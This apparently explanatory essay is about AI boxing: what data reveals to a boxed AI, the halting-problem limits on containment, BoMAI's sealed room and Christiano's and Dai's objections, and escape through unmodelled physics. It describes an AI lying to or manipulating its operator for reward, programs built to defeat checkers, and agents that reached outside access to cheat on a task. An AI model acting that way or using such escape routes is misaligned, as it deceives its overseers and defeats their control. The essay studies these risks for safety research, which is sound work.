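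The story is consistent with davidad's argument. Yudkowsky says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and davidad's first premise relies on this. The creatures broke that premise by sending pictures of their own world. An early commenter on the story similarly argued that a video of a falling rock seemed equally likely to come from humans or from any number of alien species. Another replied that physics might offer weak clues to psychology, because minds have to run on it. The AI's inferences depend on how the data correlates with the world, so half a megabyte of the wrong data could reveal a lot.

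titotal, a computational physicist, wrote a long reply to the claim about the apple. An AI could learn a great deal from the first frames, such as that objects exist and move in three dimensions, but later frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Under Newton's law, two apples attract each other, but at half a metre apart the pull is several billion times weaker than a gentle breeze, so the video would not show it. Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball to measure such a force. The video also fits many rival theories, such as that the ground pushes or pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. titotal illustrated the argument with an image of an apple and another of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made without any Newtonian gravity or general relativity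 in the code.

Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal reads him as claiming that the AI would give the correct theory a fairly high probability, but he claimed only that the AI would be considering it. The laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte of code, so an AI searching through simple theories could well find the right one. But it would also have to work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and a correct theory buried in a long list of rivals is of little use for planning. Greater intelligence can't remove every limit on inference, but designers who rely on those limits have to know what their data leaves out.

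In 2022 LessWrong held a contest to test the story. *Contest an alien message* gave readers an unexplained binary file and about two weeks to find the process that had generated it. They solved it in two days, according to *Alien message contest solution*. The file contained 2,095 numbers, most of them calculated in a simple way from one or two earlier ones. The organiser took the result as some evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy, partly because the numbers were in a standard computer format that readers recognised. The solvers already knew about human computers, and under davidad's first premise an AI would not. For the follow-up, *Challenge*, the setter used a program of similar length and expected nobody to solve it.

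Experiments with AI models also show that good predictions don't require a grasp of the underlying laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the orbits of planets accurately. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each slice of the data. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a model trained only on texts from before 1900. Given the evidence that led physicists to quantum theory, it mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea. Both results are weak evidence about an AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

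### Why the argument fails for language models

A language model trained on human text violates davidad's first premise. A page of English is strong evidence that the world contains English speakers. The model's training text also covers psychology, processors and network security, and probably AI boxing. davidad called the standard collections of web text and video "not careful". The blog post *Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) concluded "that ship has sailed" after Microsoft connected an OpenAI model to the internet through its search engine, Bing.

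A deterministic sandbox could still hide local facts from such a model, like the date or the exact machine it is running on, and these are worth hiding. But the model would already have information about how people usually build sandboxes and how operators tend to behave.

Developers can filter a specific subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained language models from scratch on the rest. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. But the models could still use the knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, so operators would also have to control what the model reads in use.

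Filtering facts out of training data works less well when hints remain in the rest of the data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it inferred that the city was Paris. Models made such inferences unreliably, especially smaller models faced with complex patterns, but the result suggests that deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not prevent a model from learning it.

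Even a simple filtering rule is hard to enforce on billions of words. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931, but it named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed because the filter had missed some later text. 张 adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. A filter meant to hide the existence of people would have to remove nearly all the text, since people wrote all of it.

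### Which useful tasks remain

davidad's argument therefore covers only AI systems that learn from something other than the human record. What they could do depends on how much each task requires them to know about our world.

| Task | What the AI has to know | Does it meet the input condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | The rules | Almost entirely |
| Proving a formal theorem | The axioms and the statement | Almost entirely |
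| Solving a packing or routing puzzle | Unlabelled numbers | Mostly |
| Designing a mechanical part in a simulator | Newtonian mechanics | Partly |
| Designing a faster processor | Current factories, materials and tools | No |
| Curing cancer | Chemistry and mammalian biology | No |
| Winning an election | Human society | No |

Formal mathematics is the most valuable task near the top. An AI could learn it from axioms and its own attempted proofs, and if it could output only proofs, little information would pass into or out of the box. The choice of theorems would still reveal something about the people who asked. The AI would also have to be a different kind of system from Claude, which learned from human writing.

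The LessWrong user who called boxing surprisingly easy pointed to "STEM AI", a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Commenters on the post answered that the format and range of the problems would reveal information about human technology and psychology. One also disputed the claim that boxing doesn't reduce performance, arguing that one team's AI could do many tasks that another's could not if only the first understood language, the economy and existing technology. The user conceded that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments to find out how much a boxed AI could do.

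The same commenter saw some value in testing safety methods on an ignorant AI. Such tests could show whether the AI pursues, in a game or a simulated world, the goals its designers intended. They couldn't show directly whether it would deceive people, because it wouldn't know that people exist. Testers could add simulated people, but the more realistic they made them, the more the AI would learn about us.

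## What can be proved about a box

Limits on input and output can make escape harder, but they don't guarantee that a box will hold. One group of researchers proved a theorem that they took to rule out total containment of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond the best human minds. Another group proved that an AI of a certain design, locked in a room with its operator, would eventually have no use for power over the outside world. Both theorems can be true because the first is about sorting all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones, while the second covers only one program in a specific setup.

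### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. The halting problem is to find a general method that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists.

Running the program and watching isn't enough, because a program that hasn't halted after a billion steps might still halt on the next one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, holds that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but a checker would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program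 as safe.

Turing's proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will halt. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halting if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

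### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, carry this result over to dangerous AI:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that correctly decides for every program *R* and input *D* whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something that definitely harms people.
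3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* halts. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

4. Anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Since nobody can solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist.

They define the *containment problem* as letting a program run if it is harmless and stopping it if it is not. A perfect solution would need Harm, so no algorithm can solve the problem for every program. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that at least one action available to it would harm people.

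### Why the theorem doesn't show that a box will fail

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence is already perfectly contained, then ask whether experts could verify that it is harmless before releasing it. The proof also requires *T* to be isolated so that it cannot hurt anyone while it runs. The theorem is therefore about the decision to release an AI, not how well a box can contain one. In a 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, but the published abstract narrows this to "total containment".

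The definition also requires a solution to let every harmless program run. A very simple algorithm can refuse everything, as a gatekeeper can, and so never release a dangerous AI. It fails as a solution only because it also blocks harmless programs.

The halting problem rules out a method that works for all programs, but as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't make every program unpredictable. A particular program running on a particular input is either harmful or harmless, and people can sometimes find out which. For example, a program that can only add two numbers and print the sum is easy to show is harmless.

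The theorem also gives no probability, since it would hold whether every AI ever built were harmless or every one were deadly. According to the paper, even in the best case people face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful, and that rate could be one in a trillion. The paper points out that people use smartphones every day without any formal guarantee that an app won't set off a catastrophe. It expresses doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but says that computability theory can't answer that question.

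Pérez-Acle measured how often the difficulty arises, using 2.2 million short random programs. Only 1.6% of them ever performed a forbidden operation, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught all of these, leaving aside programs whose behaviour the simulation couldn't settle. Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, which consulted the checker and then did the opposite. The one checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was always right, and the seven faster ones were always wrong. A capable AI that wants to get past a checker is much more like these adversarial programs than like a random one, so the low failure rate on random programs is weak evidence that a checker would stop it.

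### What a checker can still do

A gatekeeper who doesn't have to judge every program can admit only those that a checker can certify as safe. Some real systems work this way. eBPF, for example, lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system, but only if a verifier can prove them safe. This approach also rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable rulebook fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook itself. In exhaustive tests on miniature machines, the simplest safe list accepted 72% of the harmless three-state machines but only 47% of the harmless five-state ones. The proof-only box likewise rejects true statements for which the AI supplies no valid proof.

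Another way around the theorem relies on real computers being finite. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will keep repeating the same loop. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) reduces the question of alignment for an arbitrary AI model to the halting problem, and proposes building only systems that are certain to halt.

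This makes the question answerable in principle but often not in practice. Even with only 100 bits of memory, checking all 2^100 states at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A cleverer checker could be much faster on many programs, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be right about every program without taking similarly long on some of them.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI certified as safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts, however, that people can sometimes verify a fixed system at one moment.

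Some things about a box can still be proved, because the box can stay fixed while the AI inside it changes. The box's designers don't have to predict what the AI will do. For example, if a computer has no network hardware, no program running on it can send data over a network, and knowing this doesn't require solving the halting problem. But the designers do have to show that the hardware has no other way of sending data.

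### BoMAI, an AI with nothing to gain outside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an AI that should have no motive to escape. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which means it learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The usual worry about a very capable reinforcement learner is that it could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward itself, and would then have a motive to neutralise anyone who might take that control away.

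BoMAI's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps and a time limit. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The next episode begins only when an operator is back in the room and starts it.

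BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ, the total reward over the *m* steps of the current episode. Later episodes count for nothing. The case for safety is short:

1. While the door is closed, BoMAI can affect only what is in the room.
2. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door opens.
3. By then, all the rewards for the episode are already fixed.
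4. Nothing that happens outside can therefore increase the total.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step and carry out some plan, its total reward is 3.2 instead of 8. Even if the plan gave it control of every computer on Earth, that would add nothing to its reward.

The counterfactual oracle also makes escape worthless, but by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. BoMAI's operator reads everything and can reward any work that a person can judge within the episode, such as an argument or a research proposal. The operator is in the room to provide that judgment, and Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that having a person there is not a safety measure.

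### An AI that cannot leave and an AI with no reason to

BoMAI's room is meant to remove the AI's reason for trying to escape, whereas most boxes are meant to hold an AI that might be trying to.

| | An AI that cannot leave | An AI with no reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be true | Every route out is closed | Nothing outside can raise its reward in time |
| Effect of greater intelligence | It may find routes the designers missed | It sees more clearly that leaving doesn't pay |
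| What could go wrong | One overlooked route | A mistaken belief about the reward, or a goal besides reward |

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had a reason to leave, because outside access could help them cheat on their task.

In a 2019 forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, lead author Cohen offered prizes for criticism of an early draft. One commenter argued that either a secure box or an AI that doesn't want to get out would be enough on its own. Cohen replied that BoMAI lacks outside goals if and only if the box is secure. If BoMAI could increase its reward by affecting something outside before the episode ended, power over the outside world would become useful to it.

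A leak of that kind would give BoMAI both a way out and a reason to use it. The walls and the lack of motive could therefore fail together, so it would be a mistake to multiply their chances of failure as if they were independent. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the same leak caused both failures, the chance that both fail could be close to 1%, rather than the one in ten thousand that multiplying would give.

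### How BoMAI could come to expect a gain outside

The argument so far is about the room as it actually is, but BoMAI acts on what it believes about the room, which it has to learn from experience. It considers an enormous set of *world-models*, which are programs that predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get. It updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule and plans using only the most probable one.

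Suppose two of these models have predicted every past reward correctly. In the operator model, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the memory model, it is the number the computer has stored. The models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so past data can't distinguish them. But they predict different rewards if someone changes the stored number after the episode. An AI that believed the memory model could expect to gain by influencing what the operator did after leaving the room. Outside events would then matter to it, even though the room worked exactly as designed. Cohen wrote on the forum that it took him months to notice this kind of model.

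### The penalty on memory

Since the evidence can't decide between the models, Cohen and colleagues build a preference into BoMAI's starting probabilities. Each model may use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, to make its predictions during an episode. Between episodes it may use as much memory as it needs. The starting weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1,

so every extra cell makes the model less probable.

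The operator model only has to track the room during an episode. It can treat the rest of the world as frozen and compute what happened there after the episode ends. The memory model has to predict the reward before the episode ends, and that reward depends on how BoMAI's actions will affect the world and eventually the computer. The memory model should therefore need more memory during the episode than the operator model.

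Suppose the operator model needs 1,000 cells and the memory model needs 1,020, and nothing else separates them. The odds of the memory model against the operator model are β^20, which is about 1 to 8 with β = 0.9 and about 1 to a million with β = 0.5. The odds don't change as long as the two models make the same predictions.

A world-model is *benign* if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the current episode cause. The proof depends on the *space-requirements assumption*, which holds that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the real world does.

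This is plausible, because there is more to keep track of in a room and its surroundings than in the room alone. But a good model of the room has to include the operator, who thinks about the outside world. One commenter on the draft noted that simulating what the operator does after leaving might help BoMAI understand the operator's mind. The draft's assumption was about wasted computation, but the same problem could arise with memory. If predicting the operator already takes a detailed picture of the outside world, the extra memory that a dangerous model needs could be small.

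Cohen and colleagues also looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each task they took the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries on a public leaderboard. The networks for the simplest tasks, with two or three variables, had layers up to 8 or 20 units wide, while those for the two largest, with 24 variables, had layers up to 400 and 1,600 units wide. This comparison shows that larger environments tend to need larger models, but it doesn't test whether a model of a room plus its surroundings always needs more memory than a model of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled that question.

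### What "eventually, with probability approaching one" promises

Given the assumption, and a computer that nobody has tampered with, the theorem is

lim_{β→0} P(after some episode *i*₀, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) = 1.

The theorem guarantees that some value of β is small enough to give a 99% chance that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious for good. A 99.9% chance might require a smaller value. The probability approaches one as the designers lower β, which makes the penalty harsher, rather than as BoMAI completes more episodes.

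The theorem doesn't specify how small β must be or give any limit on *i*₀, so the change might come after ten episodes or ten trillion. A smaller β, which means a harsher penalty, may also delay the change, because the true model uses memory too and so starts with a lower weight. The theorem also puts no limit on what BoMAI does before episode *i*₀.

A companion theorem shows that BoMAI would eventually be useful, earning at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, and BoMAI learns from the results and asks for the mentor less and less often. Cohen explained on the forum that he used a human because an AI exploring out of pure curiosity would try dangerous things to see whether they brought reward.

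Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Its set of world-models must be vast enough to be sure of including the true one, for instance by containing every computable model. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, a simple but impractical method of searching through every line of play in a game, which came long before the Go and chess program AlphaZero. They hope that once a practical form of general intelligence exists, people can add to it the features that make BoMAI unambitious.

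### The objections of Christiano and Dai

Cohen awarded $365 for comments on the draft, including $325 to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, a longtime writer on the subject. Cohen later replaced the draft's penalty on computing time with the penalty on memory, but Christiano's and Dai's main objections apply to both versions.

Christiano objected that the operator would get answers that look good to a person rather than answers that are good. People relying on BoMAI in a complicated world could quickly fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Dai gave an example where BoMAI would have a reason to lie. Suppose the operator describes symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment, and the true answer is yes. If BoMAI says so, the operator leaves and the remaining rewards are zero, so BoMAI does better by saying no.

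Cohen accepted that BoMAI can only be relied on to give answers that seem plausible to the operator. He replied that a bad answer is not a catastrophe, so people can keep adjusting the system until it works. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside the box, and return better informed if it failed. Operators could also ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next. Dai pointed out that this argument would also be optimised to sound good, so operators would need a counterargument to it too, and the number of branches to check would grow exponentially. Cohen agreed about the growth but expected operators to get better at spotting bad reasoning. An automatic test avoids the problem for some tasks, such as designing a protein with a measurable property.

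Dai also pointed out that BoMAI has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator into giving it full marks. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that its best strategy would involve such manipulation if the episodes and answers were long enough. The operator might then leave the room with harmful but very persuasive ideas and spread them. Cohen agreed about the incentive but argued that BoMAI would have no reason to aim for any particular effect outside the room. Any disaster would therefore have to be accidental, he argued, and he considered that much less likely than a disaster that a superintelligence was trying to cause. His argument is reasonable, but it is about likelihood and is not part of the theorem.

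A more serious gap is that nothing guarantees BoMAI is benign early on. Dai asked whether there was an upper bound on how long it would take to become benign, and noted that a single bad episode might be enough for a disaster. Christiano thought safety in the limit was easier to achieve than the draft suggested, assuming nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. Whenever BoMAI acts on a false model that predicts a different result from the true one, the false model loses probability. Such a model can therefore cause trouble only a finite number of times, even without special machinery to exclude it, though one of those times could be fatal.

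Cohen replied that in his proof, the penalty is meant to rule out bad models before BoMAI acts on them, rather than letting BoMAI try dangerous plans and learn from the results. He suspected that BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole lifetime, though he hadn't proved it. The published paper gives an informal argument for this, which it calls "hand-waving". BoMAI should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, and well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

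Dai won the largest prize, $120, for a stranger objection. Some of the programs that BoMAI considers as world-models could simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might predict BoMAI's observations accurately until it relied on their model, and then mislead it for their own purposes. When Christiano pressed a related point about the draft's starting probabilities, Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that such models would dominate at some stage. He considered this very high and conceded the point.

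### Whether the model matches the machine and the room

A proof applies only to the mathematical model it uses. Alfonseca and colleagues model programs of any kind, with unlimited time and memory, and treat harm as a single operation that either happens or doesn't. A real box holds one AI on a finite machine, and people may disagree about whether the AI's actions are harmful. The theorem shows that no procedure can judge every program correctly, but it doesn't establish how well a particular laboratory could judge the AI it has.

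BoMAI's model is much closer to an actual box, so it shows more clearly what a builder would have to get right. The room must stop every signal that could affect the reward during the episode, and whether any room can do this is partly a dispute about physics. The computer must run the algorithm as written. Cohen and colleagues specify a formally verified operating system, one whose code is mathematically proved to do what it should, but that proof also assumes the hardware works correctly.

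The AI must also have no goal except maximising its reward in the current episode. In BoMAI this is true by definition, because the algorithm calculates which actions will maximise that reward. For a trained neural network, developers would have to show it separately, as they would for a counterfactual oracle. Cohen raised a version of this problem on the forum. Any practical version of BoMAI would need a faster substitute for its exhaustive search, and he thought that if the substitute broke the safety result, the most likely cause would be subprograms that pursue goals of their own.

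## Escape through physics nobody has modelled

Any proof about a box assumes something about the physical world, such as that a wall blocks radio waves or that a transistor is either on or off. An AI might get out through an effect that those assumptions leave out. The effect could come from *omitted physics*, which is known physics that the designers left out of their model of the machine. For example, a designer who treats a chip as a grid of ones and zeros omits its heat and radio noise. The effect could also come from *undiscovered physics*, meaning laws of nature that nobody has found yet. Most of the evidence that a search can get around a designer's assumptions concerns omitted physics, and it carries over poorly to undiscovered laws.

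### Cohen's sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* proposes BoMAI, an AI that earns no reward after the door to its room opens. The design needs a room that no information can leave while the door is closed. Cohen and a critic argued about this requirement in the comments on the paper in 2019. The critic pointed out that someone would have to build such a room, and would have to assume that the AI had already won over the operator. The room must therefore block signals from the operator as well as from the computer.

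Cohen replied with a design in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a vacuum, a concrete box, a second vacuum and a second concrete box. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, surrounds the outer concrete. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the machine, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. In the published version, Cohen and colleagues judge that a nation or a large company could afford the design, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

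Their argument that the room is sealed rests on three assumptions:

- Information can cross space only as vibrations in matter, moving pieces of matter, light (which includes radio) or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only a body and clothes.
- The operator can't control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Matter could escape only by breaking the glass, which would let air into the vacuum and set off the explosives. The Faraday cage blocks light at the relevant frequencies. Sound is harder to block because something solid has to support the glass box, and vibrations can travel through it. The operator has limited energy, so only a finite band of frequencies has to be dealt with. Cohen and colleagues propose damping those vibrations and then adding enough random noise to mask what remains. They don't solve the engineering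 in detail and promise only to keep the leak below a chosen number of bits.

They also consider neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. The operator's body blocks slightly more of them than air does, so a sensitive enough detector outside could in theory follow the operator's movements. But a typical person stops only about one neutrino every few years. Gravitational waves from the operator's movements would be far too weak for any detector made of known materials. Both signals pass through concrete because they hardly interact with matter, and for the same reason they are very hard to control or receive.

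### What Cohen and his critic disagreed about

The critic thought the engineering was thorough but still wouldn't trust the room to hold a superintelligence. Some of the objections were about the power supply, cooling and air. Cohen put the power supply inside the concrete, capped the power it could draw, and allowed an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice on the floor. The remaining objection was that the AI might escape in a way nobody had foreseen. Cohen said that relying on a proof of physical impossibility was different from trying to outsmart the AI. The critic answered that nobody can prove something physically impossible, only impossible under some model of physics, and that a superintelligence would quite likely have a better model than ours. The critic's example was the Alcubierre drive, a speculative scheme for travelling faster than light.

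Cohen agreed that his proof depended on a model. He wanted to assign a probability to the claim that, under the true laws of physics, an isolated person or computer with limited energy cannot send information by any route he hadn't listed. He considered this extremely likely for reasonable amounts of energy.

Cohen had also suggested that people outside couldn't detect an unknown kind of signal, since they wouldn't know it existed. The critic replied that a signal can have an effect without anyone detecting it if it can move matter or feed into some other channel, and Cohen conceded that his remark had been hasty.

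| Premise | Cohen | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| The design deals with the known routes | Accepts | Largely accepts |
| Impossibility is relative to a model of physics | Accepts | Accepts |
| An unknown effect could matter with nobody listening | Accepts, after the objection | Accepts |
| An unlisted route is very unlikely for a person or computer with little energy | Accepts | Rejects as too confident |

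The critic's argument shows that Cohen can't be certain, but it doesn't show how uncertain he should be. A better theory of physics might still make the same predictions as ours about what a person in a glass box can do. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, yet the two predict almost exactly the same path for a thrown ball. On the other hand, Cohen can't support his list of routes merely by failing to think of another one. It would help to know how often designers' lists have turned out to be incomplete.

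The critic also held that an AI that isn't safe with unlimited power isn't safe at all. That is a reason not to build such an AI, even if containment were perfect.

### Circuits that used what their designers ignored

For electronic hardware, the lists have been incomplete in surprising ways. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 of the chip's logic cells. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one, and a signal passes through a cell about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

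The procedure started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, fed it the tones and scored the output. It then bred the next 50 from the better scorers, with a few random changes. None of the first 50 showed any ability to do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit performed the task without visible error.

Only 32 cells mattered to the result, and a few of those had no wired path to the output, so a designer working from the chip's logic diagram would have deleted them as useless. But when Thompson fixed those few cells at a constant value, the circuit got worse, in one case severely. He suspected they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

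*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by picking up and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached to measure them, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

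These effects followed known physics, but the designers had left them out of their description of the circuit. A blind process of variation and selection still found them, which is good evidence that real machines interact with their surroundings in more ways than their specifications list. Security researchers have also shown that air-gapped computers can leak data through physical side effects of their normal operation.

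Feedback from the hardware was essential, however. Thompson's experiment ran about 250,000 trials of five seconds each over two to three weeks. When the researchers simulated the evolved oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can't in practice discover a new kind of sensor, because the programmer must specify in advance how the circuit can interact with the world. An AI that only reasons about its computer from a description faces a similar limit. One that can run code and measure the results is closer to Thompson's position, so davidad's proposal to deny a sandboxed AI any clock would remove useful feedback as well as information about the world.

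The evolved circuits were also fragile. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly only within the 10 °C range in which it had evolved. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best configuration lost about 7% of its score. In Layzell's oscillators, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. An AI would therefore have trouble planning such a trick for a machine it couldn't test. Fragility would matter less if it could test the machine. Thompson's population recovered perfect performance in the new position after 100 more generations.

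Both experiments also let the search rewire the circuit and ignore the rules that engineers use to keep electronics predictable. A boxed program would have less freedom, because software on an ordinary computer can only choose which instructions to run. The evolved radio was a receiver, so it is more direct evidence about information getting into a box than about an AI getting out.

### What undiscovered laws could do at everyday energies

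Designers have missed known effects, but physicists have a specific reason to expect undiscovered laws to have little influence on ordinary matter. New physics at very high energies mostly has no noticeable effect at low ones. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) points out that nobody needs to understand quantum gravity to study the everyday properties of water. A theory that describes nature only up to a certain energy, and leaves out the details above it, is called an *effective field theory*.

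*Conference Summary*, a 1992 survey of particle physics, puts a size on what such a theory leaves out. The most general theory we could expect at low energies is the standard model, which describes the known particles and the forces between them apart from gravity, plus extra terms. At energy *E*, the effects of those terms shrink roughly as

(*E* / *E*_Planck)^*k*, with *k* at least 1,

where *E*_Planck, about 10^28 electronvolts, is the energy at which physicists expect quantum gravity to become important. Electrons in a chip have energies of around one electronvolt. For them the correction would be about one part in 10^28 if *k* is 1, and one part in 10^56 if *k* is 2. New physics might begin much lower, say at 10^13 electronvolts, which is roughly the collision energy of the most powerful particle accelerator. The same formula would then give one part in 10^13 or 10^26.

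The energy in this formula is that of a single interaction between particles, which isn't the quantity Cohen proposed to limit. A day's food gives the operator several million joules, but that is less than one electronvolt for each atom in the body. A larger total energy budget wouldn't help the AI reach new physics unless it could concentrate the energy on a few particles, as an accelerator does.

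Physicists have expressed great confidence in the theories that apply at these energies. *Future Summary*, from 2001, reports that most of them believe they already have the basic laws of matter in quite precise form. *The Triumph and Limitations of Quantum Field Theory*, a 1996 talk, claims that the framework works over more than 60 orders of magnitude, from the Planck length to the edge of the universe. Experiments have come nowhere near the small end of that range, and *Conference Summary* holds that the standard model's success is no evidence that the same framework applies there. A box in a laboratory depends on physics in the everyday part of the range, where the evidence is strongest.

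This argument covers physics that appears only at high energies, so it doesn't rule out light particles that interact very weakly with ordinary matter. Such particles might pass through every wall in Cohen's design. But they would probably be as hard to use as neutrinos, since experiments would be more likely to have noticed an effect strong enough to carry a clear message.

Knowing the laws doesn't mean knowing all their consequences, which is a more serious gap. *Future Summary* acknowledges that physicists can calculate results directly from the fundamental laws only in special, simple cases, and a running computer isn't one. Some collective effect in its billions of transistors could surprise everyone without breaking any known law. A superintelligence that understood physics better might well be better at working out those consequences, and the small size of the Planck corrections doesn't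 protect against such an effect.

The critic's objection also applies to the effective-theory argument, which relies on a model of physics. However small the corrections are in that model, the chance of a surprise is at least the chance that the model is wrong in a way that affects containment.

### What an AI inside would need

To escape through a new effect, an AI would have to find it (*F*), produce it with the hardware in the box (*H*), and get a useful response from something outside (*R*). For any one effect, the chance of all three is

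P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*) × P(*R* | *F* and *H*).

The vertical bars mean "given that". The later factors are conditional because the three requirements aren't independent. An AI looking for a way out would look for effects that its own hardware can produce. Nobody has measured these probabilities for undiscovered physics, but the evidence bears on each differently.

| Requirement | Omitted physics | Undiscovered physics |
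|---|---|---|
| Find the effect | Books describe many such effects, and trials on the hardware can reveal others | The AI has to infer a law that people haven't found |
| Produce it | Ordinary components have produced surprising effects | The effect has to be usable at everyday energies and still have escaped notice |
| Get a response | Suitable receivers may already exist | Nobody has built a receiver, so the effect has to act on ordinary matter |

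Physical laws are simple, which would make an unmodelled effect easier to find for an AI that tried simple theories first. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) explains that a completely general theory would allow interactions among every possible combination of particles. With 20 types of particle, there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four, each with its own interaction strength. The real laws are a far simpler special case of this general theory.

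The AI would still have to recognise which theory is correct. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) calls the insensitivity of everyday physics to deeper theory "both a blessing and a curse", because it lets people build bridges without knowing that theory but makes the theory hard to discover. *Geometries of Quantum Field Theories* (2026) also describes the difficulty of learning about high-energy physics from low-energy experiments. An AI could check a mathematical proof by logic alone, but it would need evidence to determine which of several consistent laws holds in our universe. A model trained on scientific papers would at least have the results of past experiments, which might contain a clue that people have missed.

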